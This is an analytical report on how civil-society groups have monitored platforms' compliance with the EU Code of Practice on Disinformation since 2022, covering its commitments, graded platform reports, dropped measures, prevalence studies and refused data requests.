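# Civil-society monitoring of the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation since 2022

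## What did the platforms promise, and who checks whether they keep it?

The Code of Practice on Disinformation is a voluntary agreement in which online platforms, advertising firms, fact-checkers and non-profits set out what they will do against false and misleading content in the European Union. Platforms and advertising associations agreed on a first version in 2018, and a much longer one followed on 16 June 2022. Since 1 July 2025, the 2022 text has been a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires the largest online services to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. It was renamed the Code of Conduct on Disinformation but hardly changed, so this report calls it "the Code" under either name.

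The companies and organisations that have signed the Code define disinformation broadly, and most of the content they include is legal. Their definition covers deliberate falsehoods, influence operations, foreign interference and misinformation, meaning false claims that people share in good faith.

### From general promises to checkable ones

The 2018 version of the Code disappointed nearly everyone who examined it. According to *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024), the European Commission, media regulators and academics found some of its promises vague and others incomplete. It set no measurable objectives, and no independent party verified what the platforms claimed to have done. The Commission issued guidance on these faults in May 2021, and the signatories redrafted the text.

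In 2018, for example, companies promised to disclose political adverts publicly. The 2022 text, as the Washington think tank Brookings pointed out, adds commitments to keep labels on adverts when users share them, identify sponsors before their adverts run, and remove sponsors who do not meet the requirements.

The 2022 Code contains 44 commitments, which are general promises, and 128 measures, which are the specific steps signatories take to carry them out. Most measures also have reporting requirements. These can be descriptions of what the signatory has done (qualitative reporting elements) or figures, often broken down by country (service level indicators). The current text has 43 commitments. It omits a promise by very large platforms to pay for independent audits of their compliance, which the DSA now requires by law.

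Under Commitment 27, for example, platforms promise to give vetted researchers the data they need to study disinformation, by "developing, funding, and cooperating with an independent third-party body" that checks the researchers and their proposals. The Code of Conduct on Disinformation's page *The Code* gives the full text, which breaks the commitment down as follows.

| Measure | What the platform promises | What it must report |
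|---|---|---|
| 27.1 | Help to set up the independent body within a reasonable time | A description of its part in the process, with a detailed timeline and the outcome |
| 27.2 | Share the cost of developing the body, from 2022 onwards | The funding it has given |
| 27.3 | Share personal data with vetted researchers through the body, once it exists | A description of the cooperation, and the number of vetted projects it has worked with or given data to |
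| 27.4 | Run pilot schemes without waiting for the body | The nature of the pilots and the number of research teams, with topics or findings where possible |

An outsider can check most of this, for example by looking at whether a platform has disclosed its funding or left the box empty. But the only service level indicator is for measure 27.3, and it is meaningless until the planned third-party body exists. Soon after the signing, EU DisinfoLab (2022), a non-profit that studies disinformation, welcomed the plan for that body but found the indicator's wording unclear.

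Commitment 27 also overlaps with Article 40 of the DSA, which requires very large platforms to give vetted researchers access to data whether or not they have signed the Code. In the current preamble, the signatories accept that this duty takes precedence and describe commitment 27 as an addition that should bring "an added value". Every large platform in the Code had already dropped the commitment in early 2025, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*.

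Signatories to the Code commit only to the measures they list in a document called a subscription, and the European Commission has said that the choice is theirs. A company that leaves out a measure as irrelevant to its service must explain why. If it wants to drop a measure later, it takes a draft of the change to the permanent Task-force, which the Commission chairs and which includes signatories, regulators and EU officials. The Task-force discusses the change but cannot veto it.

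### What goes into the reports

Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, report every six months, and other signatories report once a year. They all use a common template and publish their reports in the Transparency Centre, a public website that the signatories pay for. The first reports, from early 2023, ran to 859 pages for five companies. The March 2026 reports covered July to December 2025 and were the first since the Code's status changed, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026).

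Much of what the platforms report is counts of actions they took. Ó Fathaigh (2024), in *Latest reports under the Code of Practice on Disinformation*, cites Meta's report that it removed more than 4.4 million adverts from Facebook and Instagram in the EU between January and June 2024, over 170,000 of them for breaking its misinformation policy. These figures measure effort, but without knowing how many misleading adverts ran in the same months, a reader can't tell whether Meta caught most of them or a few. The signatories therefore also promised, in commitment 41, to develop structural indicators, which measure disinformation across a whole service and could show whether the Code works.

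### What the law added in July 2025

Article 34 of the DSA obliges very large platforms to assess systemic risks, including "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", and Article 35 obliges them to take reasonable steps against the risks they find. The DSA does not oblige platforms to remove disinformation as such. These duties are broad, so Article 45 provides for voluntary codes of conduct to add detail.

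Now that the Code is a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, independent auditors check every year whether each very large platform has kept the commitments it subscribed to. Democracy Reporting International explains that if the auditors find fault, the platform has a month to act on their recommendations and must report to the Commission on what it did. EU DisinfoLab noted in 2022 that the Code had no means of enforcement apart from audits, so the quality of the audits matters a good deal. But each platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and the signatories state in the preamble that they expect benchmarks to differ from company to company. Two platforms could therefore pass an audit of the same measure against different standards.

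The other change is that the Commission can now use the Code to assess compliance with Article 35. It has said that full adherence may count as an appropriate way to reduce risk. Signing remains voluntary, and any signatory may withdraw, as Hermanns (2025) notes in *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*. But Democracy Reporting International, citing Recital 104 in the DSA's explanatory preamble, says that if a platform refuses to take part without a valid explanation, the Commission may hold this against it when judging whether it has met its duties. The group also reads the law as requiring a platform that skips a measure to show that its substitute works at least as well. It is unclear how strictly the Commission will apply this reading, and much of the Code's force depends on that.

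### Who has signed, and who left

The Transparency Centre's *Signatories* page for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation has 48 entries. They include Google, Meta and TikTok, and Microsoft appears through LinkedIn, Bing and its advertising business. The rest are smaller services such as the Czech search engine Seznam, advertising bodies, makers of detection tools, fact-checkers and non-profits.

X, formerly Twitter, is the major platform missing from the Code. It signed in 2022 and left in May 2023 under its new owner, Elon Musk. It is still subject to the DSA, and later in 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings against it, partly over its measures against information manipulation. A study that finds false content on X in 2025 may therefore bear on the DSA, but it can't show a breach of the Code, because X is no longer a signatory.

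### The monitors and their money

Eight organisations do much of the outside checking. Five of them are signatories themselves:

- Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit that works on elections and follows political debate on social media.
- AI Forensics, a European non-profit that builds its own tools to investigate the algorithms of large platforms.
- Alliance4Europe, which brings pro-democracy groups together and helped to develop DISARM, a shared vocabulary for describing the tactics of influence campaigns.
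- The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, an association that more than 40 fact-checking organisations launched in 2022.
- Science Feedback, a non-profit fact-checker that specialises in scientific claims, above all on climate and health.

EU DisinfoLab is not a signatory, nor is AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the social effects of automated systems. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of academics and fact-checkers with national and regional hubs, is not a signatory either, but it has a seat on the Task-force, and the signatories agree in the Code to work with it on monitoring.

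Watchdogs sign the Code they monitor mainly because it gives them access to the platforms. QuotaClimat, a French group that tracks climate disinformation, joined in October 2026. Torrente (2026), in *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*, calls the Code the only way for many civil-society groups to deal directly with the large platforms. Democracy Reporting International joined as a co-coordinator of the working group on elections. However, signing also means that part of the work happens in private. Mündges and Park could not judge how seriously platforms take part in the Task-force without minutes of its meetings or interviews with those present.

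Democracy Reporting International lists the German and Dutch foreign ministries, the EU and several private foundations among its backers. The other four signatories' entries in the Transparency Centre name no funders. The EU funds EDMO and also funded Mündges and Park's study through grants, so the institution that enforces the DSA finances some of the research that finds that platforms fall short. Google contributes to the European Media and Information Fund, which supports some of this work. One of the academics who helped Mündges and Park has also received grants for unrelated projects from Jigsaw, a Google unit.

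Fact-checkers have a more direct stake. Under commitment 30, platforms promise them "fair financial contributions", and some members of the fact-checkers' network, such as the Polish group Demagog, already work for Meta's and TikTok's fact-checking programmes. When the network complains that a platform has cut its spending on fact-checks, the complaint is partly about its members' income. The complaint still deserves consideration, since anyone can compare the platform's report with the Code, but the network's financial interest is a reason to trust such checks more when the method is public and others could repeat it.

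### The free-speech objection

Critics of this monitoring say that it pushes companies to suppress lawful speech. They argue that the EU could hardly ban false statements, but it can invite platforms to promise action against them, make the promises count under a law with heavy fines, and help fund groups that publish every shortfall. On this view, a platform has good reason to restrict too much, because wrongly removing a post does it less harm than a bad report. The Code's wide definition of disinformation makes the worry more serious, because it covers people who are merely mistaken.

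In the Code's preamble, the signatories acknowledge the "delicate balance" between protecting fundamental rights and taking action against "otherwise lawful content", and they commit to proportionality. Democracy Reporting International, one of the monitors, rejects the idea that platforms are cutting their commitments in order to protect free speech. It argues that firm enforcement makes online spaces more transparent and so protects users' speech and their right to information.

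Whether that reply succeeds depends on the commitment. It is stronger for commitment 27, which lets researchers see what a platform does, including what it takes down, without requiring the removal of any posts. The same is largely true of naming an advert's sponsor. The reply is weaker where a platform labels, demotes or deletes content and then reports the total, because a bigger number looks like better performance. Commitment 24 partly remedies this by requiring platforms to tell users why they acted against a post or account, hear appeals, reverse mistakes, and report how many decisions users appealed and with what result. A monitor who wants to answer the critics would examine those figures as closely as the removals.

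The US government has sided with the critics, and in 2025 it imposed sanctions on individuals in a dispute over what it regards as European censorship. In October 2026, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Civil society calls on the European Parliament to condemn pressures on #Disinfo2026* (2026), the State Department called on EU countries and Canada to withdraw their support for EU DisinfoLab's annual conference in Vilnius and pressed the organisers to change the agenda. The conference drew 650 people, and its programme included a panel on the United States as a source of information manipulation. Several sponsors removed their logos at the last minute, including the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, which also sits on the Code's Task-force. The French government did not withdraw. This account comes from one side of the dispute. The European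 Partnership for Democracy is a signatory of the Code, and AI Forensics, Alliance4Europe, Democracy Reporting International and EDMO all signed its appeal. The signatories add that funding for civil society is falling sharply at the same time.

### Three ways to fall short

A monitor can tell whether a platform's report falls short of the Code just by comparing the two texts. For example, if a company has subscribed to measure 27.2 but does not disclose its funding in the report, anyone can see the omission.

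A complete report can still be wrong, or describe a policy that the company barely enforces. Mündges and Park distinguish this gap between report and practice from missing information, and cite CovidCheck, a 2021 study of the first version of the Code by Culloty and colleagues, which found discrepancies between what platforms claimed and what they did. Finding such discrepancies takes far more work than checking whether a report is complete, because researchers have to apply for the data themselves, collect posts, look for banned adverts or put questions to a chatbot. A platform may have kept all its commitments even if researchers find it full of false posts, because most commitments concern what the platform does and few concern how much disinformation remains.

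Platforms have also withdrawn some of their promises. By Democracy Reporting International's count, the large platforms subscribed to 31 per cent fewer measures in 2025 than in 2022. A company that drops commitment 27, for example, has nothing to report on it and its auditor has nothing to check, so its compliance record may improve. Under the Code, the only way to measure this loss is to compare old subscriptions with new ones. Whether the company has replaced the commitment with anything as good is a question under the DSA.

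## Do the platforms' reports contain what the Code asks for?

About half of the answers in the platforms' first reports were incomplete. Mündges and Park led a group of academics who read everything that Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter submitted in early 2023 and graded it measure by measure. For each measure, two coders independently recorded whether the platform had left out any required descriptions or figures, and scored the whole response as 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good). Mündges and Park then reviewed the results and settled disagreements.

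| Company | Measures with missing text | Measures with missing data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44% | 53% | 2.1 |
| Meta | 52% | 65% | 2.0 |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 54% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Twitter | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| All five | 55% | 64% | 1.9 |

Twitter, which withdrew from the Code a few months later, left many sections empty and filled others with text that seemed to be copied from its website. Without Twitter, the shares fall to 49 and 58 per cent and the average rises to 2.0. The other four companies' scores are too close to rank, because they depend on the coders' judgement and the article does not report how often two coders agreed.

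The percentages also make the reports sound less complete than they are. A response counted as missing text even if it skipped only one of several relevant points, and as missing data even if the platform supplied a figure but calculated it by an unsuitable method.

Support for researchers was the weakest section, with an average of 1.6 and text missing from 83 per cent of measures. Google named Google Trends as its only public source of real-time data on YouTube. Google Trends shows what people search for, but disinformation researchers would want to know which videos YouTube flagged, removed or recommended. Political advertising scored best, at 2.2, with no missing data, but a company can score well in a section by having little to report. Three of the five companies had opted out of most of the political advertising section, and Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter pointed to their bans on political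 adverts, which Mündges and Park did not test.

Some of the figures that platforms did supply are hard to believe. Under Commitment 14, which covers manipulative tactics such as fake accounts, TikTok put its fake accounts at 0.0067 per cent of monthly users, while Meta estimated about 5 per cent for its services. On a service with 100 million monthly users, those rates would mean 6,700 and 5 million fake accounts. Mündges and Park call TikTok's figure implausibly low but did not investigate it. The two companies may have counted different things, perhaps with one reporting the fake accounts it caught and the other estimating how many exist.

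Microsoft gave LinkedIn data on only four of the twelve tactics in the template. It measured fake followers by counting the fake accounts that followed any profile or page, so an account that followed a thousand pages counted once.

The study measures the companies against the Code itself, but only on their promise to report. It covers their first reports, and they had published a second round before the article appeared.

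### What the experts thought

For the reports on January to June 2024, EDMO's researchers also asked whether the people the measures should help find them useful, a question the 2023 grading had left out. *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025) examines seven services from Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok on eight commitments to users, researchers and fact-checkers. Two reviewers read the report for each service, checked its claims against outside sources where they could, and rated compliance as low, partial or high. Between December 2024 and February 2025, 91 experts from 25 countries also answered a survey about the platforms' tools and partnerships.

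Microsoft's reports were rated low on all eight commitments. Meta's were rated partial on six and low on two. Google's were rated high on its cooperation with fact-checkers and on its use of their work, and TikTok's were rated high on data access. The experts' ratings on research differ from these ratings of the reports.

| Company | Reviewers on data access (commitment 26) | Reviewers on cooperation with researchers (commitment 28) | Experts on support for research | Times experts mentioned a data tool |
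|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Partial | Partial | Excellent | 17 |
| Google | Partial | Partial | Good | 7 |
| TikTok | High | Partial | Poor | 2 |
| Microsoft | Low | Low | Very poor | 0 |

TikTok received its high rating for documentation. It publishes instructions for its research interface, explains how to apply, and reports applications by country. But a researcher who had used the interface rated it "not useful" because its data did not match what researchers had collected directly from the site. Meta lost marks with the reviewers for not disclosing how many researchers in each country used its data, yet the experts knew its tools and mostly found them useful. A platform's rating for documentation therefore does not show how useful its tools are, or vice versa.

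The survey is the weaker half of the study. As Botan and Meyer acknowledge, it records opinions of the platforms' efforts, not their effect on disinformation. They call the respondents a representative cross-section, but recruited them from people who belong to EDMO or work with it, and only 35 gave valid answers on research. TikTok's "poor" rating is based on two mentions. The overall ratings also seem to rise with the number of tools respondents could name, since Microsoft got "very poor" for having none. Two of Meta's 17 mentions were of CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts that Meta had shut down before the survey began.

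The survey's timing may have affected the answers on fact-checking. In January 2025, while the survey was running, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Even so, the experts rated Meta's support for fact-checkers as good and TikTok's as very poor.

### The fact-checkers' own verdicts

Google's high ratings for its work with fact-checkers would surprise many fact-checkers, at least for YouTube. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) reviews each round of reports against the Code's section on fact-checking. Its review of the second half of 2024, *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), concludes that YouTube never took any real steps towards keeping its commitments. In an earlier report, YouTube listed agreements with "EU-based fact-checking organisations" that worked in countries such as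 Myanmar, Brazil and Indonesia.

Google Search had a better record. When users searched for a debunked claim, it showed fact-checks that publishers had tagged using ClaimReview, a free system. By Google's count, these fact-checks appeared more than 120 million times every six months in the EU. Botan and Meyer rated Search and YouTube together, so Search may have raised YouTube's result. Google announced in June 2025 that it would retire the feature, and the network complains that Google did not tell the Code's Task-force.

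In their reports for the second half of 2024, Google and YouTube wrote "not subscribed" under fact-checking. They were subscribed to most of those measures throughout that period and withdrew only in January 2025. The dates show a clear breach of the reporting duty.

EFCSN found Microsoft's reporting less detailed than before. In an earlier report, the company had cited the news agency AFP 41 times as a fact-checking partner, based on a subscription to AFP's fact-checking service. After EFCSN objected, Microsoft stopped naming partners for Bing and reported only that it had agreements with "independent organizations". LinkedIn relies on one partner, Reuters, for 21 European languages. In its first report, Microsoft said fact-checkers had reviewed 252 pieces of LinkedIn content. The figure was 146 in its second most recent report and 106 in its latest.

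TikTok's programme is larger, but users see little of it because its partners assess videos for the company's moderators, and the results do not appear as public fact-checks. In most cases, partners' assessments led to fewer than 1 per cent of TikTok's video removals. TikTok also warns users before they share a video labelled "unverified", and reported that 32.24 per cent then decided against sharing it, up from 29.7 per cent. The network would like more of these labels and fewer removals.

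Meta came out best. EFCSN calls its fact-checking programme "best-in-class in many respects", with 29 partners covering every EU country except Malta. Facebook used 150,000 fact-checking articles to label more than 27 million pieces of content in six months, and Instagram used 43,000 articles to label 2.2 million. Facebook users abandoned 47 per cent of attempted shares after seeing a warning, but judging the warning's effect would also require knowing how often people abandon a share without one. EFCSN objects that Meta does not let its partners fact-check politicians, and that the research tool Meta gives them does not show whether anyone has already checked a post.

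Fact-checkers have money at stake in these verdicts, and they gave the best one to a company that pays many of them. The network is also close to the platforms because it chairs the Task-force's subgroup on fact-checking, according to EFCSN's *Report September 2025* (2025). But most of its criticisms rest on the companies' own published figures, and the dispute over "not subscribed" is a factual one.

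The network also has some evidence on the free-speech objection. According to Meta's transparency reports under the DSA, users who complain about a demotion win far less often if it followed a fact-check than if it was almost any other kind. If Meta handles complaints fairly, that suggests fact-checkers make fewer mistakes than automated moderation.

### Fewer promises to report on

The reports have also become less informative because the platforms promise less. On 22 January 2025, the Commission published the platforms' subscriptions to the new code of conduct. Democracy Reporting International compared them with the 2022 subscriptions for eleven services. It counted 132 measures instead of the Code's 128 because it included four commitments that have no separate measures.

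| Part of the Code | Average measures per service, 2022 | Average measures per service, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 6.6 | 2.4 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 9.5 | 4.3 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 7.5 | 3.5 | −52% |
| Advertising placement | 6.6 | 4.1 | −38% |
| Tools for users | 10.0 | 6.7 | −33% |
| Manipulative behaviour | 4.3 | 3.8 | −11% |
| Transparency Centre, Task-force and monitoring | 32.3 | 28.0 | −13% |
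| Total | 76.8 | 52.8 | −31% |

The total understates the change, because more than half of the remaining measures concern the running of the Code, such as publishing reports and attending the Task-force. Without those, the average number of measures per service falls by 44 per cent, from 44.5 to 24.8. But the average gives small and large services the same weight. Microsoft's three services each dropped more than half of their measures, while Facebook and Instagram kept 96 each, down from 112 and 113.

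The count can't show how much the platforms' work changed, because a company may drop a measure it never carried out, as EFCSN suspects YouTube did, or continue the work after dropping the measure.

Google, Microsoft and TikTok said they dropped the measures on political advertising because they ban political adverts. Democracy Reporting International replies that a ban also needs a definition of a political advert and figures on enforcement. TikTok accepted part of this argument and committed to trying to keep publishing its figures. Google argued that the fact-checking measures were not relevant or practicable for its services and that it had other tools to help users judge information, but its subscription document does not name those tools.

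LinkedIn's reason is easier to test because the company publishes an assessment of its own risks. It told the Commission that the fact-checking measures were not proportionate to its risk profile. Democracy Reporting International found that LinkedIn's 2024 risk assessment describes election misinformation and related risks as "likely" in probability and "critical" in severity, and rates the overall risk as "high". LinkedIn also argued that fact-checking was unnecessary on top of its existing measures, and even a high risk may need no further measures if the existing ones work. But its assessment lists external fact-checkers among the existing measures, so LinkedIn relies on fact-checking to reduce the risk while declining to commit to it under the Code.

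EFCSN adds that the Code asks companies to sign up to whatever is "pertinent and relevant" to their services and does not mention proportionality. Botan and Meyer are more lenient towards Microsoft, saying its poor results should be read in light of the particular risks of its services.

LinkedIn had a better case on media literacy. It withdrew from that commitment and others partly because it considered terms such as "critical thinking" too vague to audit. Democracy Reporting International disagrees, noting that the Code specifies what companies must report for each commitment in more detail than the DSA does. But outside reviewers have also had trouble with vague terms. Botan and Meyer rate TikTok's work on media literacy as high in their summary but as partial in the chapter that discusses it. An auditor could have similar difficulty grading the same report.

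The remaining commitments on fact-checking are fragile. TikTok will keep its commitments only if other companies with similar services do the same. Meta has reserved the right to reconsider its own as it introduces Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections to posts. In September 2026, EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reported that Meta had begun to test Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, and called this Meta's clearest step yet towards phasing out professional fact-checking there. If Meta did the same in Europe and withdrew from its commitments, TikTok could withdraw too.

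### The 2026 reports and the missing audits

When the platforms published their March 2026 reports, the European Commission called the Code a "significant and meaningful benchmark" of compliance with the DSA. Digital Watch pointed out in *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* that the Commission did not comment on the quality of the reports.

No outside group seems to have graded these reports as Mündges and Park graded the first ones. EDMO's national hubs have begun yearly reviews, but the *First annual report on compliance with the code of good practice* from DE FACTO, the French hub, stops at June 2025. Two other publications deal with fact-checking. EFCSN's *The Great Retreat* (2026) came out in the same month as the platforms' reports, and its chapter on the state of the Code is about TikTok and Meta, the two companies that still subscribe to fact-checking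 measures. In *Accountability in name only*, Botan (2026) studied how Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok carry out their commitments to fact-checkers. She found that transparency "remains largely unfulfilled" and that fact-checkers are "locked out of the very governance systems they are meant to support". She submitted the article in February 2026, so it probably draws on earlier reports.

LinkedIn's *Report March 2026* (2026) covers the measures the company subscribed to in January 2025. Democracy Reporting International counts 47 of them, compared with 99 in 2022. LinkedIn could therefore score better than it did in 2023 just because it has fewer measures to report on. A fair comparison over time would use only the measures in both subscriptions and report the dropped ones separately.

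The audits that the DSA requires are further behind. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compared 23 audits that very large platforms and search engines published in late 2025. Auditors had begun to check a separate code of conduct on hate speech, but KPMG lists the disinformation Code among the changes that matter for 2026, so audits of the Code should appear in the next round. None seems to have come out by early December 2026, although the previous year's audits appeared only in late November and early December.

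The hate-speech audits suggest that some of the results under the disinformation Code may be incomplete. Seven very large platforms had signed the hate-speech code, but only five included results in their audit reports. TikTok had not yet brought the commitments into its audit, and X's auditor gave no results for individual commitments. The auditors for Facebook and Instagram declined to give an overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open. If they decline again, the two services with the most measures left under the disinformation Code will have no overall verdict on whether they comply with those measures.

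## Does what happens on the platforms match what they report?

The signatories promised figures that would help answer this question, but delivered them late and incomplete. Commitment 41 gave them nine months from signing to publish a first set of structural indicators and a first measurement. According to *Structural Indicators of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Nenadić, Brogi and colleagues, 2024), the plan was for platforms to supply the data and for the other signatories to do the measuring. In September 2022, EDMO proposed six areas to measure, including how common disinformation is, who spreads it and who sees it. By December there was still no agreement, because the platforms' data could not be compared between services. The platforms said they had done their utmost within legal constraints. According to EDMO (2023), the first results appeared in September 2023, about six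 months late. They covered two indicators in three countries, and the platforms paid for the work.

### What a deliberate search finds

TrustLab, a company that sells online-safety services, carried out this pilot. For *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence and Sources of Disinformation* (2023), its analysts in Poland, Slovakia and Spain collected false claims, mostly from fact-checking sites, and turned them into search terms. They opened new accounts on six platforms, searched for each term and kept up to five posts per search. On Twitter, 43 per cent of the posts they found were misleading, compared with 31 per cent on Facebook and 8 per cent on YouTube.

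TrustLab calls this share "discoverability". EDMO's *The first pilot measurement of structural indicators published* points out that EDMO had not proposed this measure. It describes what people find when they search for a false claim. If someone searches for a vaccine myth and a third of the results repeat it, we still don't know how often the myth reaches people who never searched for it. To find out, researchers need a random sample of what people see, but TrustLab had neither access to the platforms' internal data nor the budget to study their feeds.

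TrustLab repeated the exercise around the 2024 European elections, adding France and leaving out X. *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence of Misinformation and Sources of Disinformation* (2024) ranked Facebook worst and YouTube best. TrustLab saw no label or other action by the platform on 95 per cent of the misleading posts. The platforms may have done more than this suggests, because a search can't find posts they have removed, and users can't see when a platform has demoted a post.

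### A sample of what people see

Science Feedback came closer to what EDMO had asked for. With three other fact-checking groups, the technology company Check First and researchers at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, it ran a project called SIMODS, which measured six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. It published the results in *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025) and *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026). The method had four steps:

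1. Fact-checkers chose about 100 keywords per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half were neutral, such as "Zelensky". The others were ambiguous or typical of misleading claims, such as "vaccine side effects" and "climate scam".
2. The team gathered 2.6 million posts in March and April 2025 and 3.3 million in October 2025, and used a language model to filter out those that were off topic.
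3. From the rest, it drew 500 posts per platform and country in proportion to their views. A video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be drawn as one with 10,000.
4. A fact-checker labelled every post, and a second independently labelled a fifth of them. In the October round, the two agreed 85 per cent of the time.

Science Feedback then calculated prevalence as follows:

prevalence = misleading ÷ (misleading + credible + unverifiable) × 100

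Prevalence is the share of misleading posts among those labelled misleading, credible or unverifiable (mostly opinion). The formula leaves out abusive posts and "borderline" ones, which support a misleading story without stating a falsehood. Suppose fact-checkers label 400 relevant posts and find 60 misleading, 150 credible, 90 unverifiable and 100 abusive or borderline. Prevalence is 60 ÷ 300, or 20 per cent. Including the last 100 posts in the total would lower it to 15 per cent. The same change would lower TikTok's real figure for October from 25 per cent to about 19.

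| Platform | Prevalence, spring 2025 (95% interval) | Prevalence, October 2025 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20.2% (17.7–22.6) | 25.0% (22.6–27.5) |
| Facebook | 13.4% (11.5–15.4) | 14.9% (13.2–16.8) |
| YouTube | 8.5% (6.9–10.2) | 12.3% (10.6–13.9) |
| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) |
| Instagram | 8.0% (6.4–9.4) | 7.7% (6.5–9.2) |
| LinkedIn | 2.3% (1.3–3.2) | 1.0% (0.5–1.5) |

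These shares cover posts on topics the researchers chose for their high risk of misinformation, not everything users see. The researchers also dropped any ambiguous or suspect keyword that returned no viral misinformation in its first 20 results. The share will be far below 25 per cent for a TikTok user who watches mostly cooking and football. LinkedIn's low figure may be partly due to the method, because the company supplied a random sample of posts, while the researchers had to search the other platforms.

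Science Feedback considers only the rises on TikTok and YouTube statistically significant. But those are also the two platforms where its October data included posts from the companies' official research interfaces, which it could not use in spring. Its margins of error also do not account for its choice of keywords. Some of the same researchers found in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) that this choice can add more uncertainty than sampling does. The ranking, with TikTok at the top and LinkedIn at the bottom, is therefore more reliable than the changes over time.

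### Did X do better by leaving?

In October, TikTok and Facebook scored worse than X, which had left the Code more than two years earlier. YouTube's estimate was also worse than X's, but their margins of error overlap.

This doesn't show that the Code has no effect. Measuring its effect would require comparing each platform with itself before it signed, and no one took a comparable measurement then. The platforms also differ in ways unrelated to the Code. For example, about half of the misleading posts on TikTok and Facebook concerned health, and a service that attracts a lot of health advice will tend to score badly in a study that covers health. X also took part during the Code's first year and still has to comply with the DSA.

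X also looks worse on follower growth. Accounts that repeatedly misled people gained followers about 3.5 times as fast as credible accounts on X, while credible accounts grew faster on TikTok.

### Who gets attention, and who gets paid

The Code encourages platforms to make trustworthy sources more visible. To see whether they do, Science Feedback compared accounts that had posted at least two misleading items with accounts that were almost entirely credible. It measured engagement as likes, comments and shares per post per 1,000 followers. In October, the misleading accounts got about 11 times as much engagement as the credible ones on YouTube, 10 times as much on X and twice as much on TikTok. There was no significant difference on LinkedIn. Science Feedback calls this ratio the misinformation premium and takes it as a sign that the platforms' algorithms amplify misleading accounts.

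The evidence for that explanation is mixed. On X, Instagram and TikTok, accounts in neither group, many of which post opinion, got even more engagement per follower than the misleading accounts. Some of the premium may therefore reflect how little people react to ordinary news. The jump on X from about 4 in spring to 10 is also uncertain, because for some accounts the researchers had to use posts from January 2026 instead of October.

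In 2024, TrustLab found that on all five platforms, posts by accounts it classed as spreading disinformation got less engagement than other posts, so the premium does not mean that misleading accounts get more attention overall. TrustLab did not adjust for follower counts, and credible accounts have far more followers. On YouTube, they average 1.5 million, compared with 440,000 for misleading accounts.

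Science Feedback cites commitment 1 of the Code, a specific promise about advertising money. Of 103 misleading YouTube channels large enough to qualify for a share of advertising revenue, 81 per cent appeared to earn money, compared with 90 per cent of credible channels. On Facebook, the figures were 22 and 51 per cent. The researchers counted a YouTube channel as earning if they saw adverts on at least three of its last ten videos. But YouTube can also run adverts on channels that get no share of the revenue, so the true figure may be lower. These results alone can't show a breach of the Code, because all the signatories in the study except LinkedIn had dropped some of their measures on advertising revenue in early 2025.

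The October round also found AI-generated images and videos in 24 per cent of the misleading posts on TikTok and 19 per cent of those on YouTube. Across all platforms, only 16.5 per cent of these AI-generated posts had a visible label. The report gives labelling rates of 14 per cent for TikTok, 1.8 for Facebook, 0.9 for YouTube and zero elsewhere, but if those were the rates on each platform, the overall rate couldn't be above 14 per cent. They are probably each platform's labelled posts as a percentage of the AI-generated posts on all platforms, in which case they don't show which platform labels best.

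Some of the other posts may have had labels that were hard to find. Meta puts its label in a menu, and YouTube puts its label in the video description. The closest match in the Code is commitment 15, under which platforms that run AI systems set policies against manipulative uses, for example by warning users. It does not require platforms to label every AI-generated post, and Science Feedback does not link its finding to this commitment.

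Science Feedback wants the Commission to use prevalence and the misinformation premium as formal tests of compliance. That would strengthen the free-speech objection, since platforms could improve their scores by removing lawful posts. The risk would be greatest with the project's wider measure of "problematic" content, because it includes borderline posts that may be factually accurate. That measure reached 43 per cent on TikTok.

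### Refused requests for data

Better measurements depend on data that most platforms have not provided. In December 2024, Science Feedback used Article 40(12) of the DSA, which covers public data, to ask all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language. Only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok and YouTube later opened their research interfaces, which allow keyword searches but don't provide random samples. Meta did not respond, so the researchers searched its content library by hand. X refused in January 2025, saying the project did not concern a systemic risk under Article 34, and a year later had still not answered an appeal. In January 2026, Science Feedback asked the six platforms which accounts and posts earned money. None had replied by the time it published its second report.

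Democracy Reporting International took X to court after the company failed to provide data in time for the German election of February 2025. According to the organisation's Code report for January to June 2025, the Berlin Regional Court ruled in May, about three months after the election, that it could hear the case, so researchers do not have to sue in Ireland, where X has its European headquarters.

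These refusals fall under the DSA more than the Code, since every large platform has dropped commitment 27 on sharing data. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for the same reason.

### Undeclared adverts and cloned news sites

Investigations of a single practice can come closer to testing a promise. Before the 2024 European elections, AI Forensics studied political adverts on Meta's services that advertisers had not declared as such. In its *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report for April to July 2024, the group estimates that Meta's moderation caught less than 5 per cent of them. The estimate depends on the group's own judgement of which adverts were political. AI Forensics also reports that 60 per cent of the adverts Meta did moderate did not fit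 the company's guidelines on political advertising, which seems to mean that Meta often flagged adverts that were not political.

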